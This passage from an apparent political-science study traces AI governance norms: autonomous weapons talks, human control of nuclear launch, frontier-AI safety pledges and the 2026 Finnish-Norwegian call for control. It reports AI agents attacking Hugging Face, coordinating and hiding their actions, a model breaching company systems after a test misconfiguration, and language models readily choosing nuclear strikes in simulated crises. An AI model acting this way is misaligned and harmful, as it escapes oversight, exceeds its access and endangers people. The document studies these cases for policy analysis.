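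DuPont's motives mattered little because independent scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer. With frontier AI, the companies control most of the evidence. Campaigners have responded in different ways. The organisers of the Pro-Human Declaration deliberately left out industry leaders such as Altman and Musk, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, however, accepted senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Amodei's embedded evaluators could supply independent evidence, but only if the companies cannot choose or dismiss them, or decide what they publish.

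## Human control over autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

Campaigners were seeking limits on autonomous weapons ten years before the first well-known open letter about frontier models. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, so the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The campaigners want a norm that people must keep control over these weapons. A related norm would reserve the decision to launch nuclear weapons for humans. Most states have voted for both norms, far more than the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to cascade through other states. But no treaty contains either norm, and several of the strongest military powers refuse to bind themselves.

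### From "killer robots" to human control

Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013, so it had the backing of a gatekeeper from the start. That year the British group Article 36 proposed that states require "meaningful human control" over attacks. The phrase helped diplomats to agree on something before they had defined an autonomous weapon, because they could insist on human control without settling where autonomy begins.

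The phrase left open how much control is meaningful. An officer who approves each strike has meaningful control by any definition, but one who chooses an area and a type of target and then lets the weapon search has much less. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, instead requires an "appropriate" level of human judgement, as Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* notes. That level could be close to zero when missiles are approaching a ship faster than its crew can react.

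Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Resolutions on these weapons also have broad support at the UN General Assembly, but that support has stopped growing. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with the United States, Israel and Burundi joining the opponents. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a further resolution, which the Assembly's disarmament committee approved. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes this resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

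In September 2026 the convention's group of experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the text's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but complained that Russia and the United States had weakened much of the rest. The two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a *Washington Post* report based on documents and three unnamed people. The delegations removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack, along with references to ethics, traceability, and design and development. Neither government rejected human control as such, but most of the provisions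 they removed would have helped others check whether anyone was exercising it.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The conference instead gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, the same complaint it had made at the previous review conference (ICRC 2021).

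### Why a large majority has not produced a cascade

The figure of 163 overstates support for a treaty. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 during the November conference. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea neither opposed the Assembly's 2025 resolution nor abstained, yet in Geneva all five preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays *The Guardian*. Assembly resolutions on this subject do not oblige states to change their weapons. In Granovetter's terms, a government may have a low threshold for voting yes and a much higher one for accepting a binding rule.

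Even so, 95 states is about half the world's states, and support for the landmine ban was cascading at 60. The convention's consensus rule explains part of the difference, because it lets any of the 128 parties block a decision. Seventy of them, a majority, already supported negotiations in September. Russia also used procedure to slow the talks, and its objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Russians had negotiated in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept. In a cascade, one expects the holdouts to face pressure, but the consensus rule puts it on the supporters, who must keep weakening the text to satisfy the last objector.

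The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Supporters of the landmine ban, dissatisfied with the same convention, started a separate process in October 1996 and had a treaty 14 months later. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots has suggested using the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The supporters have hesitated partly because a treaty made elsewhere would probably lack the United States, Russia and Israel, which are critical because they develop or use the weapons in question. A treaty among countries that were never likely to build such weapons would restrain few armies, though it might make the weapons more shameful for others to use.

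Whether a country has these weapons does not fully explain its position on a new protocol. RBC-Ukraine lists Ukraine, China and Iran among those that supported one or were open to it. Ukraine relies on drones that can steer themselves on the final approach after jamming cuts them off from their pilots. It may expect a protocol to allow them, because the ICRC does not ask for a ban on every autonomous weapon. Cordula Droege, a director at the ICRC, wants a treaty that draws red lines, above all against machines that target human beings, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). A rationalist would add that a country risks little by supporting a protocol while it can count on Russia to block it.

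The weapons are also spreading while the talks continue. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them on a large scale, so no army had to give up a weapon it relied on. But armies in Ukraine have already learned that partial autonomy works, and manufacturers have customers for it. Activists say drones that can strike independently have been used in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If that is right, states still have time to adopt a norm against the most autonomous systems, but less time to limit drones that only finish an attack a pilot began.

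### A strategy borrowed from landmines

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer offered a different explanation in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). They compared autonomous weapons with blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and argued that the campaign had copied a strategy that worked against those weapons but does not suit autonomous ones.

Campaigners against landmines could show one to a minister, introduce the minister to someone who had lost a leg to it, and ask for a ban on all such weapons. Autonomy is harder to single out because it is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, sometimes by changing only the software. Two drones may look identical even though a pilot chooses the target for one and a program chooses it for the other. The chain from cause to harm is also longer, since programmers, commanders and manufacturers may all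 share responsibility. Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns against bodily harm work best when that chain is short and clear, which suggests that a campaign against autonomous weapons would be harder for that reason alone.

Rosert and Sauer also thought that campaigners relied too much on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That claim was persuasive in the case of mines, which will never be able to make the distinction. But software may improve, and governments can then answer that accurate autonomous weapons would spare civilians. Rosert and Sauer thought it safer to argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also favoured a requirement of human control over a simple ban on a category of weapon.

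The campaign now comes closer to what Rosert and Sauer recommended. Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on systems that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on other systems. Droege's red lines also rest on a moral argument. These arguments have not yet produced a treaty, which suggests that the choice of argument was only part of the problem. Rosert and Sauer can explain why the public has been slower to recoil from autonomous weapons than from mines, but a better argument would not have removed Russia's veto.

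### Norms that form through use

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) that norms emerge not only from advocacy, where most accounts begin, but also from the way armed forces design, test and use weapons. Engineers decide what operators see on the screen and how long they have to object. Trainers teach operators when to trust the machine, and commanders plan operations around its speed. After some years a certain amount of human involvement seems normal, and officials may come to regard it as sufficient, even if nobody has proposed it as a norm or persuaded a government to accept it. Habit can therefore come at the start of a norm's development, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink place it mainly at the end of the norm life cycle.

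Air defence is the best example because armies have automated it for decades. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. A person had authorised the shot, but it is doubtful whether that was meaningful control.

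AI that recommends targets raises the same question about human control. An Israeli intelligence officer told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza marked by a system called Lavender. IANS relays a report that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. One person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have less than a minute and a half for each, though a large staff could take longer. People still order the strikes, so these systems are not autonomous weapons. But if a few seconds of checking comes to count as human control, a treaty that requires human control will change little.

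However, officers may hurry through their checks while believing that they should not, so a common practice is not yet a norm. The Israeli army denied that it used an AI system to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined each target independently. In saying this, the army accepted that people should do the checking. Its reply is also consistent with Bode and Huelss's claim, since an army can keep that rule while requiring less and less of the person who applies it. Their view would have stronger support if armies openly defended very short checks as adequate and their allies protested little.

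If Bode and Huelss are right, people make many of the decisions that determine human control long before a battle, when they design the weapon and train its operators. The reference to design and development was among the references removed from the September text.

### Who controls a nuclear launch

Nuclear-armed governments have been more willing to accept human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain it for all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear use. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

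In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over these systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The votes against came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six of the nine nuclear-armed states, including all three governments that had made the 2022 promise.

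Two other votes at the same meeting help to narrow down the reason.

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
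| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |

The American vote is unsurprising, since the United States opposed all three resolutions and several on outer space. Britain and France opposed only the nuclear one, so they evidently did not object to the Assembly discussing military AI. They may have objected to the nuclear resolution's scope. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the resolution covered entire systems, and computers have operated parts of those systems for decades. Britain and France may also have read "oversight" as inviting outsiders to ask how those secret systems work.

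Britain and France may also have objected to voting with supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans these weapons outright. A resolution supporting the treaty received 119 votes at the same meeting, almost as many as the AI text. The two majorities may not have consisted of the same states, but the AI text's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons would have appealed to the treaty's supporters. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence could accept human control and still reject a demand for it from that majority. The treaty's first review conference, scheduled for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York, could do little to change this. The treaty's parties have no nuclear weapons, so their support for human control would not restrain any launch system.

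Constructivists and rationalists can both explain these votes. Constructivists see a disagreement over who may define the norm and what it covers, since governments that reject a text can still hold the principle. The Americans told the Geneva conference that Trump and Xi had discussed, at the APEC summit, the need for human control over autonomous weapons, yet they still declined a binding treaty. The strongest powers seem to prefer stating such principles among themselves. Rationalists would say that leaders give up nothing by accepting the principle, because none of them wants a machine to take away the power to start or avoid a nuclear war.

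A better test is a case where automation would have been useful. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them before they could order a reply. Their engineers built a system called Perimeter, which could transmit launch orders if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command. By most accounts, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, which would have made retaliation more certain, but rejected it and left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. They may have feared a false alarm more than they disapproved of a machine starting a nuclear war, so even this case does not prove that a norm restrained them.

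### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

One argument for human control is that people have inhibitions that machines may lack, such as a taboo on using nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested whether language models would show similar restraint. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash (all since superseded) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

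Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The two sides moved at the same time. They had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only a verbal description of each. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing one side's chosen action with a more violent one, and informed only that side. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

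The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and in 76 per cent at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Their output mostly described tactical strikes as a practical tool and contained no expressions of horror at them. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear step, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

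The models did treat all-out nuclear war differently. It happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the accident rule escalated to full-scale war. GPT-5.2 also tried to confine its strikes to military targets. It used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline, but every time in games with one. Payne concludes that the models respected a boundary but placed it just before total annihilation, whereas human leaders have placed it before any nuclear use.

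The design encouraged escalation. Each game had a winner, and some scenarios included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. Payne gave one of the leaders a risk-tolerant personality. He built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so we cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The study also had no human players for comparison, and people might have been reckless too when nobody would really die.

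Other evidence suggests that human players would have been more cautious. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied American war games from the Cold War and found that officials and officers were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a game. Payne also cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's results therefore give reason to doubt that models learn the taboo simply from human writing about nuclear war, though they cannot show how a newer model would behave in a real crisis.

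Payne offers two explanations. The taboo may depend on fear and on images such as those of Hiroshima, which a model can describe but may not feel. Or the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because no leader has yet faced a crisis as severe as these scenarios. The second explanation would weaken the case that human control makes nuclear use less likely.

Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and the promises of 2022 and 2024 would rule that out. Governments are more likely to use AI to interpret warnings and suggest options. A president with ten minutes to respond might approve a strike because a model had recommended it. This would meet the Biden–Xi statement's requirement that a human make the decision, even though the model's output would have determined which options looked reasonable.

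## From ethical principles to demands for control of frontier models

Governments agreed on principles for civilian AI sooner and more easily than on limits for weapons. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the Recommendation on AI of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The Recommendation's five principles are that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, and be secure, and that somebody should be accountable for it. A month later the G20, whose members include China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the Recommendation. UNESCO's 193 members adopted their own Recommendation in 2021. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it.

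This norm has more adopters than any other AI norm. If a norm reaches its tipping point when about a third of states accept it, this one did so by 2021 at the latest.

### What near-universal principles have changed

The OECD's work has had its clearest effect through the definition of an "AI system" that its members agreed on. European Union lawmakers used nearly the same words in the AI Act, as did the drafters of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. The definition is a constitutive norm with practical consequences, because it determines which products the law covers.

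Effects on conduct are harder to find. Many countries published national AI policies before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation, so it cannot explain those policies. Its rejection of social scoring and mass surveillance is a better test, because this is one of the few specific limits that governments accepted. The EU then banned most social scoring, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Russia had adopted the same Recommendation, yet in 2022 the Moscow police used facial recognition in the metro to detain people they thought might protest. UNESCO has no power to punish this and only asks its members for a report every four years.

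Governments that already disliked a practice turned the principle into law, while those that relied on it carried on. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* helps explain why this was possible. Companies and civil society groups take part in many of the talks, but states still decide the agenda, the text and how to carry it out. Rationalists would expect states to adopt such principles readily, since they give up nothing by doing so. Constructivists can point to how officials describe their conduct. Moscow's authorities present the cameras as a way of catching criminals, which suggests that they expect people to object to the other use. This is evidence that the norm has an audience, but not that the police have accepted it.

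### Whether declarations lose value as they multiply

Some critics think that the growing number of declarations does harm. Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, compares declarations to banknotes, which buy less when a central bank prints more of them but the economy produces no more goods. When governments issue more declarations without more means of enforcing them, each does less to change what people expect and do. The first declaration on a subject can set an agenda and the second may reinforce it, but the tenth or twentieth mainly shows that governments cannot do more than issue declarations.

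Floridi cites one study that had already found 84 documents containing AI ethics principles in 2019, and another showing that the most repeated principles were also the most abstract. He argues that companies and officials cannot easily tell which declarations have any force, so they discount all of them, including the serious ones. This hurts the people most exposed to AI's harms the most, because they seem to be protected already and politicians therefore feel less pressure to protect them.

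The usual reply is that soft law, norms that are not legally binding, often comes before hard law. For example, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space in 1963, which became the basis for a treaty in 1967. Floridi accepts this and has defended soft law himself. He distinguishes "iterative" soft law, which moves step by step towards binding rules, from "substitutive" soft law, which replaces them. Europe's data protection law followed decades of non-binding frameworks, and the AI Act drew on principles from expert groups that included Floridi.

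Floridi looks for four features to tell the two apart in advance: a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding instrument, duties for identifiable actors, and some monitoring or reporting. A text with none of them is almost certainly substitutive. He judges UNESCO's Recommendation and the summit declarations to be mostly substitutive, and only the OECD's principles, which benefit from the organisation's peer review, to be arguably iterative. This seems a little harsh on UNESCO, since its members have to report.

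A bigger difficulty is that declarations may multiply because powerful states refuse anything stronger, in which case they are a symptom of that refusal and do little damage of their own. Floridi comes close to conceding this when he writes that the actors best placed to bring order to the system have the least incentive to do so. To show that the declarations themselves do harm, he would need evidence that pressure for regulation fell after governments issued them.

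Floridi proposes testing his claim by whether successive declarations have made binding agreements more likely. The international record mostly supports him. The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in 2024, but it leaves governments much choice over how to apply it to private companies. Domestic law supports him less, since legislators in Europe and two American states now require frontier developers to do some of what companies had promised voluntarily.

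### Publishing safety plans and promising to stop

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks and to stop at thresholds they set themselves. Four more joined later. Several places now require companies by law to publish such plans, but the promise to stop has weakened.

The companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their plans, and about a dozen of the twenty did so by then or soon afterwards. In August 2025 the AI Act began to require developers of the most capable models sold in the EU to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A Californian law in force since January 2026 makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. China has required security assessments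 of public chatbots since 2023, though mainly to keep out forbidden content.

The Seoul commitments were better than most declarations by Floridi's criteria, since they gave identifiable companies a task and a deadline. It is less clear how far they caused the laws. The EU was already drafting the AI Act before the Seoul summit, and California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The companies probably found it easier to accept a law that required documents they were already writing. A rationalist would say this is why the publishing norm spread. Even so, a company could once have quietly dropped its promise, whereas doing so in California would now be illegal.

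California's legislature may matter more to this norm than most members of the United Nations, because several of the leading frontier developers have their headquarters in the state. The usual way of counting a norm's adopters, which Finnemore and Sikkink used, misses this because it counts countries.

People have also begun to react to breaches. In March 2025 Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and published a short one weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the promise it had made in Seoul. Nobody penalised Google, but it replied that it was keeping its commitments, and so accepted that they applied to it. The delay had not harmed the parliamentarians, so their complaint is better evidence of a norm than a rival company's would have been.

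In 2023, before the Seoul summit, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It removed the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

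In Panke and Petersohn's account, norms start to disappear when violations go unpunished. Anthropic did not need to violate anything, because each company had written its own thresholds and policy and could revise its promise before it became hard to keep. Such a norm can weaken without anyone breaking it, which makes it hard for others to know when to protest.

Granovetter's thresholds help show what changed. A company that will pause whatever its rivals do has a threshold of zero, and can start a chain in which others pause too. A company that will pause only if it is well ahead or if others also hold back has a higher threshold. If every company's threshold is above zero, none moves first, although all might prefer that everyone paused. Defenders of the revision can answer that the old pledge was never credible, because a careful company that stopped alone would let less careful ones take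 the lead. On that view, Anthropic's threshold was always above zero, and the company only admitted this when it revised the pledge.

Two facts suggest that the norm has not disappeared. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports, so it still accepted that it owed the public an account of the dangers. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach, although its written policy had become more permissive the year before. Both companies showed more restraint that summer than one would have expected from their policies alone.

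President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It again concerns oversight rather than stopping development. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. It is notable mainly for who signed it. Only weeks earlier Trump had dismissed the need for guardrails on AI, yet he evidently saw some advantage in being seen to ask companies for them. We will not know how seriously the signatories take the accord until an auditor reports findings that embarrass them.

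### The Hugging Face incident and the Finnish-Norwegian call

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that they worked together, left notes for one another and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its model Claude had breached three companies' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave it access to the internet. Governments that worried about loss of control had until then relied mostly on forecasts and laboratory results, but they could now point to companies that had been hacked.

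On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The leaders declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", wording close to what diplomats use about weapons. They ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution". This institution would set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when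 AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

The leaders asked for evaluators with good access nine days after Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in companies, though the timing does not show that the drafters took the idea from him. Amodei had also called for a slowdown, but the leaders did not explicitly ask for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The Hindustan Times reports that they created no binding rules, did not specify the thresholds and set up no agency.

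Press counts of the signatories differ. enikos.gr's *AI*, like many other reports, lists 22 countries, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 countries and the European Commission. The official list at the launch has 22 names, but one is Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and two are Finland's president and prime minister. The list therefore covers 20 states, the number the Finnish presidency gave in its announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Eleven of these states are European, none is Latin American, and three (Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates) signed through their foreign ministers.

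A third of the UN's 193 members would be about 65 states, so the call began with 20 states, less than a third of the number at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a cascade. Eight of the 20 belong to the EU, and counting von der Leyen's signature for the other nineteen members, whom she cannot commit to such a statement, would raise the total only to 39. A small start does not mean much by itself, since the landmine ban began with a single country. But the landmine campaigners were asking governments to give up their own weapons, whereas most of the 20 states have no company that builds frontier models and so were mainly asking others to accept limits.

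The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the states that did not sign. The United States and China matter most because their companies build nearly all of the most capable models. Of the states that did sign, the Netherlands may be the most important. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government can influence who builds frontier models even though the country has no leading developer.

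The text is mild, so the burden of complying with it is a weaker explanation for the absences. Trump had vowed two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and American and Chinese officials were discussing their own channel for talking about AI. The strongest powers seem to have preferred dealing with each other, as with nuclear launches. Britain may have wanted to lead an agreement itself. Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he hoped to broker a global one during Britain's presidency of the G20.

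Stubb and Støre had tried to make their proposal acceptable to the powers that stayed away. In an interview with *Politico*, relayed by enikos.gr, Stubb argued that guardrails would benefit both China and the United States. He personally would have liked a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but he wanted to leave its form open so that nobody would reject it merely because it belonged to the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and the British G20 presidency would take up the idea. As norm entrepreneurs usually do, they adapted the proposal to the people who could block it. The risk is that a text vague enough for the United States to accept would not require it to do anything.

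Some campaigners thought the leaders were asking for the wrong thing. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed their wish to prevent harm but told reporters that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology, according to cash.ch. He argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, but that the EU and the American government could act at once by enforcing existing European rules and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He said the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

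Spielkamp is right that existing law could do more, but it might not reach executives as easily as he suggests. The main American law against hacking generally requires intentional access to a system, which is hard to prove when engineers did not know what their agents were doing. His proposal is also compatible with the call. Von der Leyen, who signed it, leads the European Commission, which can fine developers of frontier models under the AI Act. Whether the Commission uses that power after a serious incident will be better evidence of its commitment than her signature.

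### Later support from Paris and London

France did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call but produced its own text. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 people, most of them on video, that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names six states that signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All but France had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September, so the two texts together have the support of only 21 states. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed.

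Most of the new supporters were companies. Ten signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. Google and Meta did not, although both had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier. This suggests that who is asking affects whether a company signs, at least among American companies that want good relations with their government. However, OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts.

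ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes more specific duties than those in the September text. Developers promised to disclose their systems' capabilities and known risks, help qualified outside experts evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm. The signatories also agreed to collect non-sensitive evaluation results in a public repository, which would give outsiders some way to check on them.

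The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement. The signatories set no common limits on risk, so a developer has to be able to switch a system off but does not have to say when it would. In this respect the Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to stop at thresholds they set themselves. Leaders from Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended the meeting, but their countries do not appear among the signatories.

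Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to work more closely on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreement brings Britain closer to one of the call's two founders, but it is not an endorsement of the call. If Britain does broker an agreement at the G20, the United States and China will both take part in the negotiations, and a text they accept would matter more than another forty signatures from countries without frontier developers.

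The table places the four civilian norms in the life cycle as they stood in November 2026.

| Norm | States committed | Critical states | Form | Response to breaches | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be fair, transparent, safe and accountable | Nearly all | United States and China both joined | Recommendations and resolutions, partly turned into law in the EU | Criticism, and fines for some practices in the EU | Past the tipping point in words, internalized only in part |
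| Frontier developers should test their models and publish safety plans | 27 EU members by law, plus California and New York | United States has a voluntary accord but no federal law; China mainly reviews content | Law in some places, company promises elsewhere | Complaints from legislators, with fines now possible | Late emergence |
| Developers should stop if they cannot control the risk | None by law; 20 companies promised in Seoul | Neither the United States nor China requires it | Company policies that each company can rewrite | No penalty when companies loosened their policies | Early emergence, and weaker on paper since 2025 |
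| An international body should oversee frontier models | 20 asked UN members to explore it | United States and China absent | Political declaration | None, since no rules exist yet | Early emergence |

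## National identities and positions on AI governance

In the same week of September 2026, Finland and Norway asked UN members to explore an international body for frontier AI, and the United States told the Security Council that it rejected global governance of AI altogether. Power and industry explain some of this difference, since American companies build most of the models such a body would oversee. Constructivists add that governments have different ideas of what kind of country they lead. Some proposals that seem natural to an official who thinks of their country as a technological leader would seem strange to one from a small country that has always relied on rules.

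### From a self-image to a position

A country's self-image makes some roles seem natural and others unthinkable. A government that sees its country as a mediator will offer to host talks without calculating the benefits each time, and its officials will tell colleagues and voters that a country like theirs ought to do this. The role also depends on whether other states accept it. A country can't mediate if they decline its invitations, and if they all accept, its government will find it awkward to stop hosting.

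In a 1970 study, the political scientist K. J. Holsti compared foreign policy statements from 71 countries and found that governments typically claimed several roles at once. This makes identity harder to use as an explanation. A government with several roles can pick whichever suits its interests at the time, so researchers have to specify beforehand which role they expect it to follow.

Sceptics think governments invoke identity to disguise market and security interests. In *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, De Roucy-Rochegonde (2025) attributes governments' differing priorities both to their interests and to their attitudes towards norms and regulation. That is probably right, but it leaves open how much each contributes.

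Identity explains a state's position better than interests do if the state gives something up to hold the position, if the position survives a change in the state's interests, or if it changes along with the state's self-image while interests stay the same. New Zealand is a fairly clear case. In the mid-1980s its government closed its ports to nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships, and the United States suspended its security guarantee in response. New Zealand kept the ban after the Cold War ended, and by then many New Zealanders saw being nuclear-free as part of their national identity. The country could, however, bear the loss of the guarantee because nobody was threatening to invade.

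As with norms, evidence of a country's self-image has to come from something other than the behaviour that the self-image is supposed to explain. A self-image can be sincere even when it suits the country's interests. For example, people in a country with a large AI industry may honestly think of it as a leader.

| State | Self-image | What interest alone could explain | What would point to identity |
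|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Defender of rights that sets standards for others | Rules that mainly burden foreign companies | Keeping the rules when European companies object |
| United States | Technological leader and sovereign nation | Rejecting limits on its own companies | Rejecting even bodies that have no power over it |
| China | Responsible major power and champion of developing countries | Asking others to share technology while it is behind | Still sharing technology after taking the lead |
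| Britain | Convener | Hosting talks that bring prestige | Backing an agreement that its main ally dislikes |
| India | Voice of the developing world | Asking for access to AI | Siding with poorer countries at a cost to its own security or trade |
| Finland, Norway, Canada, Singapore | Responsible smaller powers | Wanting rules that bind larger states | Accepting rules that cost them something too |

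### The European Union as a normative power

In 2002 the political scientist Ian Manners called the EU a "normative power", meaning that it can shape what other countries regard as normal. He argued that the EU was inclined to promote principles such as human rights and the rule of law abroad because its members had founded it on them. His main example was the EU's campaign against the death penalty, which it pressed on the United States as well as China, though it had little to gain materially.

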